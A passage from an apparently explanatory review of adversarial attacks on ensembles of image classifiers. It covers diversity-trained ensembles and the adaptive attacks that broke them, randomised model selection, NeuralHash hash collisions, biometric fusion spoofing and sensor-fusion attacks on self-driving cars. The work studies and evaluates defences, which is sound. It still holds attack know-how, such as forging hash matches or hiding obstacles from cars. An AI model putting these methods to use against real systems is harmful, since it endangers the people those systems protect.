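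However, the count doesn't measure how far away a suitable region is. By the cosine formula, fooling 160 perpendicular models takes a perturbation 12.6 times as long as fooling one. An input that fools a hundred models might therefore no longer look like the original.

In a different test of ensembles, Fort trained ten small CIFAR-10 networks from different random starting weights, averaged the scores of up to ten, and attacked 128 images with a single perturbation. The attack could redirect fewer images as the ensemble grew, so the extra models evidently constrained the attacker somewhat. But the attack only had to fool the average, so the test doesn't show how many of the ten networks a single input could have fooled individually.

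## Can models be trained not to share weaknesses?

Fooling several models with one input takes a larger perturbation if their weaknesses differ, but networks trained separately on the same data tend to have similar ones. Since 2019, researchers have tried to train networks together so that they agree on ordinary inputs but no small perturbation fools them all. They also hoped to avoid the accuracy loss that comes with adversarial training, because each network could keep using patterns that are easy to change as long as the others used different ones.

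Most of these ensembles average their members' probabilities and choose the class with the highest average. An attacker then only has to give a wrong class the highest average, which can be easier than fooling every member.

### What the methods penalise

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which penalises the networks in an ensemble for assigning similar probabilities to the wrong classes as one another. For each training image, ADP treats each network's wrong-class probabilities as a vector and scales it to length 1. It measures diversity as the squared volume that these vectors span. With two networks, this is 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between the vectors.

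Suppose two networks are shown a photograph of a dog, and each assigns 70% probability to "dog". If one assigns the remaining 30% to "cat" and the second assigns it to "truck", the diversity is 1. If both assign 20% to "cat" and 10% to "truck", it is 0. Higher diversity is meant to make a perturbation that pushes one network towards "cat" less likely to push the other the same way. ADP also rewards uncertainty in the averaged prediction. Without that reward, each network could assign 100% to the true class, leaving no wrong-class probabilities to diversify.

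Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, penalised gradients that point the same way. Their gradient alignment loss (GAL) is

log Σ exp(cos(∇Lₐ, ∇L_b)), summed over all pairs of networks a and b

where ∇Lₐ is the gradient of network a's loss with respect to the input. The exponential gives the most closely aligned pairs the most weight.

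In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained each network on images that fool the others. For example, the trainer perturbs a photograph of a ship until one layer of network A gives nearly the same output as it does for a photograph of a dog. The picture still looks like a ship, but network A tends to classify it as a dog. The trainer then teaches network B to classify it as a ship, and repeats the process with the networks' roles swapped. Unlike adversarial training, this method doesn't require network A to resist images made to fool it.

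After DVERGE training, only 3–6% of the images that fooled one of three networks also fooled another. With ADP the figure was 60–70%, and between two of the GAL networks it was over 80%.

### Why perpendicular gradients are not enough

GAL compares the gradients around the original image, but a gradient can change direction as the attacker moves away from that image. *TRS* (2021) therefore penalises both similar gradients and gradients that change quickly from place to place.

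If a perturbation δ fools network A but is perpendicular to network B's gradient at the original image, B's loss doesn't rise at first. If B's gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, then by a standard result in calculus, B's loss can rise by at most β‖δ‖²/2. For a perturbation of length 0.5, that limit is 0.25 if β is 2 and 2.5 if β is 20. With two classes, a network's answer switches when its loss reaches about 0.69. So if B's loss starts near zero, the perturbation can't fool B when β is 2, but it may when β is 20. A's gradient must also change slowly, or the perturbation that fools A may point far from A's original gradient and closer to B's.

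Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning*, showed that the angle between gradients is an incomplete measure even if the networks are perfectly linear. For a linear model with output f(x) and correct output y, the highest squared loss an attacker can cause within a budget ε is

(|f(x) − y| + ε‖∇f(x)‖)²

Multiplying this out gives one term for the error, one for the length of the gradient, and one for their product. Guo and colleagues compared each term for the ensemble with its average over the members, and called the three differences prediction diversity, gradient diversity and cross diversity. The ensemble's loss equals the members' average loss minus these three differences. Prediction diversity matters most at small budgets and the other two at larger ones.

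The cosine between two gradients does not depend on their lengths. Two perpendicular gradients of length 1 average to a gradient of length 0.71. If their lengths are 1.9 and 0.1, the average has length 0.95, although the cosine is still 0. Guo and colleagues constructed two pairs of linear models with the same cosine and the same average individual loss, but with ensemble losses of 8 and about 7.2. When they increased the number of networks from 2 to 12 in an experiment on CIFAR-10, the ensemble's loss under attack kept falling, while the average cosine barely changed.

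They also proved that calculating the exact diversity of two ReLU networks is NP-hard, so they treat the networks as linear. The decomposition therefore leaves out the changes in gradient that TRS is meant to limit.

### First claims and stronger attacks

Pang and colleagues reported that ADP raised a three-network ensemble's accuracy under PGD from 23.4% to 48.4%. The attack could change each colour value by up to 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255, in ten steps of 0.001. PGD starts at a random point, so a colour value that began at one end of its allowed range could get no further than the middle.

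Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked the same ensemble in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), adding one change at a time:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, 10 steps | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| A second attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original | 5% |
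| The second attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Three attempts of 250 steps take 2,250 gradient computations across the three networks, so the original claim depended on an attack that stopped too soon.

They also tested an ensemble based on error-correcting codes. Each network learns to answer a different yes-or-no question, such as whether the image belongs to one of five classes, and the ensemble chooses the class whose list of correct answers best matches the networks' outputs. Its designers had reported 57% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5. The second figure should have raised doubts, because a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same plain grey. The calculations that combined the networks' outputs had made the gradients numerically unstable, and an attack that bypassed those calculations cut accuracy at 0.031 to under 5%.

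Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, found that ensembles were less robust than even strong general-purpose attacks had suggested. One reason is that a network that is almost certain of its answer contributes very little gradient to the averaged probabilities. Another is that networks trained to have different gradients partly cancel each other out when the attacker adds those gradients up. Their attack, also called MORA, uses the networks' raw scores and adjusts each network's weight at every step according to how easy that network is to attack. It could often defeat an ensemble of eight networks by fooling only three of them.

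The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.01. The earlier figures come from previous evaluations or from Yu and colleagues' reproductions, so they don't always match the original claims.

| Method | Networks | No attack | Earlier figure | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 3 | 92.9% | 29.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| ADP | 8 | 93.5% | 20.2% | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| GAL | 3 | 89.4% | 19.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
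| GAL | 8 | 92.5% | 56.3% | 37.5% | 27.4% |
| DVERGE | 3 | 92.0% | 47.4% | 30.6% | 25.3% |
| DVERGE | 8 | 91.7% | 59.6% | 56.7% | 55.6% |
| TRS | 3 | 70.0% | 19.7% | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| TRS | 8 | 73.0% | 23.6% | 16.5% | 15.6% |

MORA needed at most 1,400 steps per image, compared with 4,900 for AutoAttack. Against transfer attacks, GAL raised one ensemble's accuracy from 10.2% to 50.0%. Kariyappa and Qureshi claimed robustness for GAL only against such attacks, so the white-box results don't contradict them.

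DVERGE with eight networks lost only four points, so most of its robustness at this budget appears to be real. But this robustness holds only for small perturbations. Yu and colleagues measured 23.3% at a budget of 0.02, and Guo and colleagues measured 1.7% at 0.03 on their own eight-network version. Yu and colleagues think DVERGE did better than the other methods because it trains on adversarial images, which also makes its training take about five times as much computation as ADP's.

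### One network as its own ensemble

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, built an ensemble from a single network. They gave the network copies of the image at four resolutions, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, with random noise and small shifts. They also attached a simple classifier to each of many layers, because a perturbation that changes the final layer's output from "dog" to "car" may not change the output of the classifiers at earlier layers.

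Averaging these classifiers' scores would let one outweigh the rest. The CrossMax method first adjusts the scores so that no classifier or class can dominate. For each class, it then uses the median score or, when the scores come from layers of one network, a score near the top, such as the third-highest.

One model trained without adversarial examples reportedly reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. These figures were comparable to those of the best adversarially trained networks. Attacks on the model also changed images in ways people could recognise, such as adding features of the target class, which the researchers took as a sign of robustness.

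Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the model with the published code and attacked it on 100 images from each dataset:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages scores instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
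| The same, averaging gradients over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

CrossMax had mostly hidden the gradient, so images built against the simpler copy worked better than a direct attack. The final attack used up to 400 steps with up to 100 gradients each, or up to 40,000 gradients per image. That is far more than the 60 in an ordinary PGD test, but anyone with a graphics card could still run it.

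The first version of this evaluation mistakenly reported almost no robustness. It ran PGD in up to 20 rounds and measured each round's budget from the previous round's result instead of from the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the total change could reach 160 brightness levels instead of 8. The evaluators acknowledged the error, and the figures in the table come from their corrected version.

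Fort also reported a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger model under a correctly limited adaptive attack, still well below the 48% first claimed. Zhang and colleagues could not test the larger models because the designers had not released them.

Fort argued that some of the successful attacks also change what people see. When he showed a lecture audience two attacked images and a short list of classes, most people chose the same classes as the model, labelling a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. Two images are too few to show how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their perturbations were recognisable and others were not.

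### The defenders' reply

Some defenders have responded by adding more varied members to their ensembles. *ATHENA* (2020) combines many weak defences, each a classifier that works on a differently transformed image. One experiment tested ensembles of 2 to 14 members drawn from a library of 22. Larger and more diverse ensembles made fewer errors, and against one version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, the worst ensemble's error rate fell from 50% to 26%. The experiment appears to have used standard attacks instead of adaptive ones, which are designed for each ensemble. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) tested ensembles of this kind with adaptive attacks and concluded that such ensembles don't provide the expected robustness.

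Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, proved that two networks combined make fewer errors than one on certain difficult inputs. These inputs are pairs that are similar but belong to different classes, where a network that gets one right tends to get the other wrong. Combining two networks lowers the expected error if each has at least a 42.5% chance of classifying an input from such a pair correctly, and does so by a large enough margin. The proof also assumes that the networks' losses are fairly smooth.

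The theorem covers a fixed set of inputs, so it doesn't limit an attacker who searches for new ones after seeing both networks. It also compares an ensemble of two networks with a single network of the same kind, so the ensemble has twice as many weights.

Deng and Mu used the theorem to motivate iGAT, which builds adversarial images against the whole ensemble and divides them among its members for training. They reported improvements of up to 17% in existing ensembles under white-box and black-box attacks. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) returned to error-correcting codes with more diverse networks and a new architecture. They found the result more robust to adaptive attacks than ordinary ensembles, and adversarial training improved it further.

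Guo and colleagues used their decomposition to design AdvEOAP. It trains each network adversarially and applies a version of ADP's diversity term to the networks' predictions on adversarial images instead of ordinary ones. They compared it with earlier methods using eight small networks on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 0.03:

| Ensemble | PGD, 20 steps | MORA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvEOAP | 53.0% | 48.3% | 47.9% |
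| ADP with adversarial training | 46.8% | 42.9% | 42.2% |
| TRS | 37.5% | 32.8% | 32.6% |
| iGAT applied to ADP | 18.0% | 12.4% | 12.1% |
| DVERGE | 4.8% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| ADP | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GAL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

MORA targets ensembles in general and was not designed for AdvEOAP. Guo and colleagues also tried five attacks meant for defences with random or hidden gradients. One of them left AdvEOAP with 42.0% accuracy and adversarially trained ADP with 40.8%. If that attack used the same budget as AutoAttack, AdvEOAP is less robust than the AutoAttack figure suggests, and its lead over ADP is much smaller.

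The results for the older methods also depend on who trained them. TRS kept 32.6% accuracy here but only 15.6% in Yu and colleagues' tests, even though those tests allowed changes only a third as large, so the two groups must have trained it quite differently.

### Diversity at equal size

To test whether diversity itself helps, researchers have to compare ensembles of the same total size. Yang and colleagues did this with ensembles of five small networks. They trained one with ordinary adversarial training, building every perturbation against the whole ensemble, and another with both adversarial training and DVERGE. The combination was more accurate on unmodified images and more robust to transfer attacks, but less robust to white-box attacks with larger perturbations. Yang and colleagues think this is because the networks have limited capacity, and using it for diverse but fragile patterns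 leaves less for robust ones.

Adding more networks to this combination didn't help against white-box attacks either. At a budget of 0.03, Yu and colleagues measured 42.7% robust accuracy with three networks, 40.8% with five and 39.4% with eight. The extra networks did raise accuracy on unmodified images, from 83.8% to 86.7%.

Other diversity terms have slightly improved robustness in ensembles of equal size. Pang and colleagues reported that ADP raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ensemble from 32.8% to 36.2% at a perturbation budget of 0.02. They used the same ten-step attack that had overstated ADP's robustness without adversarial training. When Guo and colleagues trained AdvEOAP with and without its diversity term, the term raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 50.8% to 52.0% under an automatically tuned form of PGD, so almost all of the ensemble's robustness came from adversarial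 training.

These comparisons keep the number of networks the same, so they don't show whether one network with eight times as many weights would do better than eight small ones. The best single network on RobustBench is far more robust than these ensembles against perturbations of similar size, but it is much larger and was trained on far more data.

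## What changes when a model is secret, chosen at random, or outvoted?

An attacker who knows every model can search for one input that fools them all. If some models are hidden, the attacker has to build the input without them. The chance that it works then depends on how often the hidden models fail together, what the system reveals after each attempt, and how it combines the models' answers.

### When probabilities multiply

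Suppose a system accepts an input only if three hidden models all accept it, and a disguised input fools each model with probability 0.2. If the three outcomes are independent, the input fools all three with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so the attacker would need 125 attempts on average.

Now suppose that half of the attacker's inputs each fool any given model with probability 0.4, independently of the other models, and the other half never work. Each model still fails on 20% of inputs. But an input from the first half fools all three models with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, so the joint rate over all inputs is 3.2%, and the attacker needs only about 31 attempts on average. If the models all failed on exactly the same inputs, the joint rate would be 20%, and the second and third models would not make the attack any harder.

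In the example with good and bad inputs, the models' answers to any given input are independent. The models fail together more than 0.8% of the time only because some inputs work better than others. Multiplying the average rates is therefore safe only if the models share no weaknesses and every input has the same chance of success. Neither condition is likely to hold, since adversarial inputs often transfer between models trained on similar data.

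Joint rates also describe inputs made in some fixed way, but an attacker who can search will look for the rare input that fools every model. In *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022) tested for such inputs more directly. They say two networks have a mutual error near an image if some input within the perturbation budget makes both wrong. They looked for mutual errors with a verifier, a program that either finds such an input or proves that none exists. They trained ten small networks, picked five for an ensemble, and swapped the members that had the most mutual errors for networks they had left out.

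Verification gets exponentially harder as networks are added, so Amir and colleagues checked pairs of networks instead of all five together. An input that fools all five must also fool every pair, so a joint failure is impossible if any pair can't be fooled by the same input. Even if every pair can be fooled, there may be no input that fools all five, because each pair might fail on a different one.

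### What each answer gives away

The figure of 125 attempts assumes that the attacker learns only whether all three models accepted. If the system instead reports each model's answer, and each model examines a different part of the input, the attacker can keep any part that works and change only the rest. Working on one part at a time takes 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 attempts on average, and working on all three at once takes about 9. With ten models, the average is nearly 9.8 million attempts with a single verdict, but at most 50 with separate answers.

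Image classifiers usually take the same pixels as input, so a change that fools one model can undo progress on another, and the saving is smaller. But separate scores also let the attacker reuse queries. Estimating one model's gradient from 100 random directions takes 101 queries. If every answer includes all the models' scores, the same 101 queries can be used to estimate every model's gradient, so a joint attack needs no more queries per step than an attack on one model.

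An attacker who sees only a single combined verdict can still search methodically. Three models that must all accept an input act as one larger classifier with its own decision boundary. An attacker who has any input that all three accept can use a label-only attack, such as HopSkipJump, to move it towards the input they want. This may take thousands of queries, but there is no general reason for the number to multiply with each added model.

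The attacker is worst off when the model is hidden and they can't see its outputs, for example because it runs later on a server that sends nothing back. They can then rely only on transfer.

### Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021, Apple announced a system that would check photographs on users' devices for known images of child sexual abuse before they were uploaded to iCloud. The system used NeuralHash, a neural network that turns an image into a 96-bit string called a hash. Similar images were meant to get the same or nearly the same hash. The system would compare each photograph's hash with a database of hashes of banned images, in effect classifying the photograph as a match or not.

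The network had to be on the device to do this, and programmers soon extracted it. Within days, they had published unrelated images with the same hash. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, then extracted the network from a Mac and attacked it on 10,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Attacker's goal | Success | Average gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
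| Give a harmless image a hash from the database | 90.8% | 1,190 |
| Change an image's hash | 100% | 5.4 |

The first attack could be used to frame someone, and the second to hide a banned image. Flipping one bit is enough to change the hash, but the researchers could flip more than half of the bits on every image. Mirroring the picture, which takes no technical knowledge, flipped 29% of the bits on average.

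Apple had planned for forged matches. According to its published design, an account would come under review only after about 30 matches. Apple's server would then check the matching images with a second, undisclosed hash, and human reviewers would look at those that still matched. To frame someone, an attacker would need images that each fooled NeuralHash, the undisclosed hash and a human reviewer.

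Nobody outside Apple could test whether images that fooled NeuralHash would also fool the second hash. Struppek and colleagues mention a hidden hash on the server as a possible protection against forged matches, but they didn't test one. They also had no access to the real database, so they used the hashes of 20,580 dog photographs and aimed each image at the closest one. Apple abandoned the system in December 2022 without launching it, so there is no evidence from real use either.

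The second hash would not have helped against someone hiding a banned image. A photograph that NeuralHash failed to match would never have reached the second check, so the attacker only had to fool the model on their own device.

### All, any, majority or average

The rule for combining models determines how many of them an attacker has to fool. The table gives results for five independent checks, each of which accepts an attacker's input with probability 20% and wrongly rejects 1% of legitimate inputs.

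| Rule | Attacker's input accepted | Legitimate input rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One check only | 20% | 1% |
| All five must accept | 0.03% | 4.9% |
| At least three must accept | 5.8% | 0.001% |
| Any one may accept | 67% | 0.00000001% |

Requiring all five checks to accept an input gives the best protection, but if each check independently rejects 1% of legitimate inputs, the defender turns away 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% of them. For a service with a million legitimate users a day, that means 49,000 wrongful rejections instead of the 10,000 from a single check. If the checks tend to reject the same legitimate inputs, the rejection rate is closer to 1%.

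The defender can loosen the five checks until together they reject only 1%, or 0.2% each, but looser checks are easier to fool. If loosening them raised the attacker's chance of fooling each check from 20% to 30%, the chance of fooling all five would rise about eightfold, from 0.03% to 0.24%.

Requiring an input to pass only one of several checks is less secure than having a single check, because the attacker can choose the weakest. A company might still do this for convenience, for example by letting customers log in with either a face or a fingerprint.

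A majority vote looks like a good compromise. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that if the models fail independently under a given attack, the chance of fooling a majority falls exponentially as the number of models grows. This requires each model to fail less than half the time. The theorem also needs the independence that real models lack, and the paper treats dependent models separately. In the earlier example, where half of the inputs succeed at 0.4 per model and the rest never do, a majority vote helps much less:

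| Number of models | All inputs succeed at 0.2 | Half succeed at 0.4, half never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 17.6% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 12.3% |

Averaging the scores can let one model outweigh the rest. Suppose a system accepts an input if the average score from three models is above zero, and each model gives a fraudulent input −5. If an attacker alters the input so that one model's score rises to 12 and the other two scores stay the same, the average becomes 0.67. The system then accepts the input, even though two of the three models still reject it.

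Averaging probabilities limits this effect, because no model can contribute more than 1. If the threshold is 0.5 and one fooled model outputs 1, the other two must still average more than 0.25 for the attack to succeed. A median limits the effect further, since the median of 12, −5 and −5 is −5. *CEAR* (2026) includes a version for networks with many classes, called the geometric median. This is the point with the smallest total distance to all the networks' outputs, and one extreme output can move it only a limited distance. An attacker who knows the rule can still try to fool a majority of the models.

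An averaged ensemble can be less robust than each of its members. Suppose an attacker can fool only model A on one photograph and only model B on another, each by a wide margin. Each model fails on one photograph, but their average fails on both. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) point out in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* that averaging scores therefore carries no worst-case guarantee, although averaged ensembles often do well in practice.

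### Giving each customer a different model

A defender can also train several models and use only one of them for each customer or each input. This takes no more computation per input than a single model does. The attacker may know all the models but not which one they will face.

Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *'What's in the box?!'*, proposed giving each customer's copy of a product one of several models at random. They trained the models together and penalised any model whose loss rose when the input moved along another model's gradient. They then attacked a set of four CIFAR-10 networks with 20 steps of PGD and the usual budget of about 8/255:

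| Networks the attacker used | Accuracy of those networks | Accuracy of the others |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0% | 89–96% |
| Two | 0% | 91–97% |
| Three | 0–0.1% | 97–98% |
| All four | 0–0.1% | – |

An attacker who has one copy can therefore fool about a quarter of customers. Training had mostly stopped adversarial inputs from transferring between networks, but when the attacker had all four, one perturbation within the same size limit fooled them all on nearly every image.

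The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to collect the models. If all versions are equally common and the attacker buys copies at random, getting all four models takes about 8 purchases on average, and getting a full set of eight takes about 22. That is cheap for a phone app but expensive for a car.

The protection also depends on how many people the attacker targets. An attacker with a single target has a one-in-four chance of success, but one who sends malware to a million people still reaches about 250,000 of them. Each network has no resistance to an attack built for it. Attacks designed to transfer between networks did somewhat better. A version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that pushes inputs well past the decision boundary lowered the other networks' accuracy to 84% with four networks and 79% with eight.

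### Drawing a model for each input

A server can instead pick a model at random for each input. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues proved in *Randomization matters* (2020) that for any fixed two-class classifier, some random mixture of two classifiers does better in the worst case. The mixture combines the original classifier with one that performs as well as possible against the best attack on the original. The proof assumes that the attacker doesn't randomise and incurs a small penalty for altering inputs, and it doesn't establish how large the improvement is.

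To test the idea, they trained one CIFAR-10 network adversarially and a second on adversarial images built against the first. The system used the second network 20% of the time. Against perturbations of up to 8/255, the system classified 55% of attacked images correctly, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that this gain came from a weak attack. Pinot and colleagues had run PGD on the average loss of the two networks, weighted by how often the system used each. In the earlier example, two linear models each use a different feature, both boundaries are at a distance of 1, and the L2 budget is 1.2. If the system uses each model half the time, an attacker who moves the input 1.2 along either feature succeeds half the time. But the gradient of the average loss points between the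 two features, so following it moves the input about 0.85 along each and fools neither model.

Their attack, ARC, considers the models one at a time, starting with the one the system uses most often. For each model, it tries a step towards that model's nearest boundary and keeps the step only if the mixture's expected accuracy doesn't rise. The table shows the accuracy left after each attack, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

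| Randomly used networks | Average-loss attack | ARC | One adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, trained by Pinot and colleagues' method, CIFAR-10 | 61.1% | 40.7% | 45.7% |
| Two, trained by Pinot and colleagues' method, ImageNet | 35.9% | 19.5% | 24.3% |
| Three, trained with DVERGE, CIFAR-10 | 43.4% | 14.9% | 45.7% |

In all three cases, the defender would have done better to use one adversarially trained network every time. Simple arithmetic could have shown that the 61.1% figure was too high. The system used the first network about 90% of the time, and that network classified only 45.7% of images correctly under an ordinary attack aimed at it alone. Even if the second network had been right on every image, the mixture's accuracy under that attack would have been at most 0.9 × 45.7% + 0.1 × 100% = 51%.

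An accuracy of 14.9% means that a single perturbation fooled, on average, more than 2.5 of the three DVERGE networks. The networks had seemed well suited to being chosen at random because each was about 87% accurate on images built to fool another.

### When random choice helps

In their 2023 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out exactly when choosing between two models at random helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can fool each model, and let P be the share on which the attacker can fool either model but not both with the same perturbation. Random choice helps only if P is greater than the difference between η₁ and η₂. The defender should then use each model half the time, and the attacker succeeds at a rate of

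(η₁ + η₂ − P) / 2

For example, if the attacker can fool one model on 50% of inputs and the other on 60%, and P is 20%, choosing between them at random lowers the attacker's success rate to 45%. If P is only 5%, the defender should always use the more robust model. In Pinot and colleagues' mixture, the attacker could fool the second network on essentially every image, so P would have had to be very large for random choice to help.

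Choosing at random among M equally robust models can reduce the attacker's success rate by at most a factor of M, and only if no perturbation fools two of them. Real gains are much smaller. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained five small CIFAR-10 networks one after another, each on attacks against the mixture so far. Choosing among them at random raised robust accuracy from 42.0% for a single network to 47.4%. A fivefold reduction in the attacker's success rate would have raised it to 88%. Five networks trained adversarially without any attempt to make them differ reached 45.8%, so most of the gain came from using several networks.

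Choosing a network at random takes less computation than averaging several. With four networks, random choice reached 46.4% and a specially trained averaged ensemble reached 46.3%, but the ensemble had to run all four networks on every image. Random choice among equally robust models also can't do worse than using one of them, whereas averaging them can.

### Trying the same input again

All these accuracy figures are for one attempt per image. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) considered an attacker who submits the same input repeatedly. If a randomised system classifies the input correctly with probability p each time, the probability that it does so N times in a row is p^N. If an input fools one of three models, and the system picks one of them at random for each attempt, the input gets through on the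 first attempt 33% of the time, within five attempts 87% of the time and within ten 98%. The attacker needs no gradient or search, only repeated attempts, which would not help against a fixed model because it would give the same answer every time.

Choosing a model at random is therefore most useful when a failed attempt carries a penalty, such as when a bank blocks a card after one suspicious payment. If attackers can retry without penalty, they only need an input that fools one of the models.

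Lucas and colleagues recommend removing randomness from defences where possible. Randomised smoothing, for example, can use the same noise for every prediction. When it averaged over five or more noisy copies, its accuracy under PGD was about the same as with fresh noise. The results were less clear for DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with an image-generating network. Under attack, its accuracy was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern, and 83% when it alternated between two patterns. DiffPure therefore kept most of its robustness without randomness, but the 21-point loss is large.

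Random decisions can also be hard to justify to the people they affect. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) found that random classifiers can be harder to game than fixed ones under certain conditions, but noted that existing regulations may limit their use in some areas. A bank might have trouble explaining why it refused a loan it would have granted on another random draw.

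### Keeping one model secret

In *PUBDEF*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) compared choosing a model at random with training a single secret model. They assumed that the attacker builds adversarial inputs on public models and doesn't train a surrogate or search by querying the target. They trained four defenders, each against PGD attacks from a different public model. If attacker and defender each chose among their four options as well as possible, the defender would be right 73% of the time. A single network trained against all four attacks was right 90% to 96% of the time, depending on the attack.

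PubDef, the defence they built on this result, needs to train on attacks from only three or four public models. They tested it against 264 transfer attacks, made by applying 11 methods to 24 public models. The table shows its accuracy on ImageNet under the strongest of these attacks, with changes to each image limited in the L-infinity norm.

| Model | No attack | Strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
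| Undefended | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef's accuracy on unmodified images was within two points of the undefended model's. On CIFAR-10, it kept 88.6% accuracy under the strongest attack. An attacker who could try several of the 264 attacks on each image would probably fool it more often, since the 88.6% figure comes from applying one attack to all the images.

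This robustness depends on the attacker using only the methods the defence assumes. PGD with access to the weights reduced PubDef's accuracy to 0%. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack reduced it to 8.8% with 1,000 queries, while an adversarially trained network kept 67.3%. Adding random noise to each input raised PubDef's accuracy under Square Attack to 79.8%, but lowered its accuracy on unmodified images from 96.1% to 88.9%. An attacker who trained their own surrogate might also get around the defence. PubDef therefore suits a company that can keep its weights secret and limit queries, but is a poor choice for software that runs on customers' devices.

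### Does an attacker have to fool every part?

Combining different kinds of evidence does not always force an attacker to fake all of it, though designers often believe it does. A biometric system, for example, might compare both a face and a fingerprint with stored records. In *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks*, Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju (2009) found that the usual ways of combining the scores could let in an attacker who faked only one trait.

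Many systems use likelihood ratios, which measure how much more likely a score is for the real user than for an impostor. For example, suppose an attacker presents an excellent fake fingerprint with a ratio of 5,000 and their own face with a ratio of 1/20. The system multiplies the two and gets 250. If its threshold is 100, it accepts the attacker even though the face clearly doesn't match. The high fingerprint ratio outweighs the low face ratio, just as one extreme score can pull up an average.

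Rodrigues and colleagues proposed two combining rules that account for how easy each trait is to fake. The defender could also require each trait to match separately. An attacker with a perfect fake fingerprint would then get in only if the system also mistook their face for the user's. However, the system would reject more genuine users, because a mismatch on either trait would be enough to reject them.

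The early studies assumed that a fake trait scores as well as a real one. Biggio, Akhtar and colleagues (2012) tested this with physical fake faces and fingerprints in *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks*. They confirmed that faking one trait can be enough, but found that the assumption can be too pessimistic. A defender who relies on it may wrongly reject more genuine users than the real threat justifies.

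Self-driving cars often combine cameras with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. To hide an obstacle from such a car, an attacker may have to fool both sensors. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, did this with a single object by altering the shape of an ordinary item, such as a traffic cone. They changed its shape because shape affects both the camera image and the pattern of laser reflections. They searched for a shape that minimised the chance that the combined system would detect the object, much like a joint attack on several known models.

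The altered objects went undetected more than 90% of the time across several object types and two open-source driving systems. In simulation, a car using one of these systems hit the object in every run. The researchers also 3D-printed objects and recorded them with real cameras and lidar, but didn't crash a real car. They knew how both parts of the system worked, and an attacker without that knowledge would have to rely on transfer. Using two kinds of sensor rules out attacks that affect only one of them, such as a printed pattern on a flat surface, but both sensors respond to the shape of the same object.

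## What do attackers spend against systems in use?

Researchers usually download a classifier and feed adversarial inputs straight into it. Someone attacking a product in use also has to get past the rest of the system around the classifier, and the attack has to earn more than it costs.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes Facebook's spam defences at the time. The first layer looked for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for accounts that behaved unlike ordinary users. Only the fourth examined the content of a post, using the kind of classifier that researchers attack. A blocked spammer usually couldn't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post could lead to a ban one day and a puzzle to solve the next. The first layer would probably also cut off a label-only attack, which sends thousands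 of similar queries.

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

A phishing page imitates a well-known website to steal passwords or card numbers. Apruzzese and colleagues studied the records of a commercial phishing detector that combines several image classifiers, each with its own task, such as recognising logos or finding login forms. In July 2022, the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and was unsure about 9,174 of them. The researchers looked through 4,600 of these before finding 100 that might be adversarial inputs.

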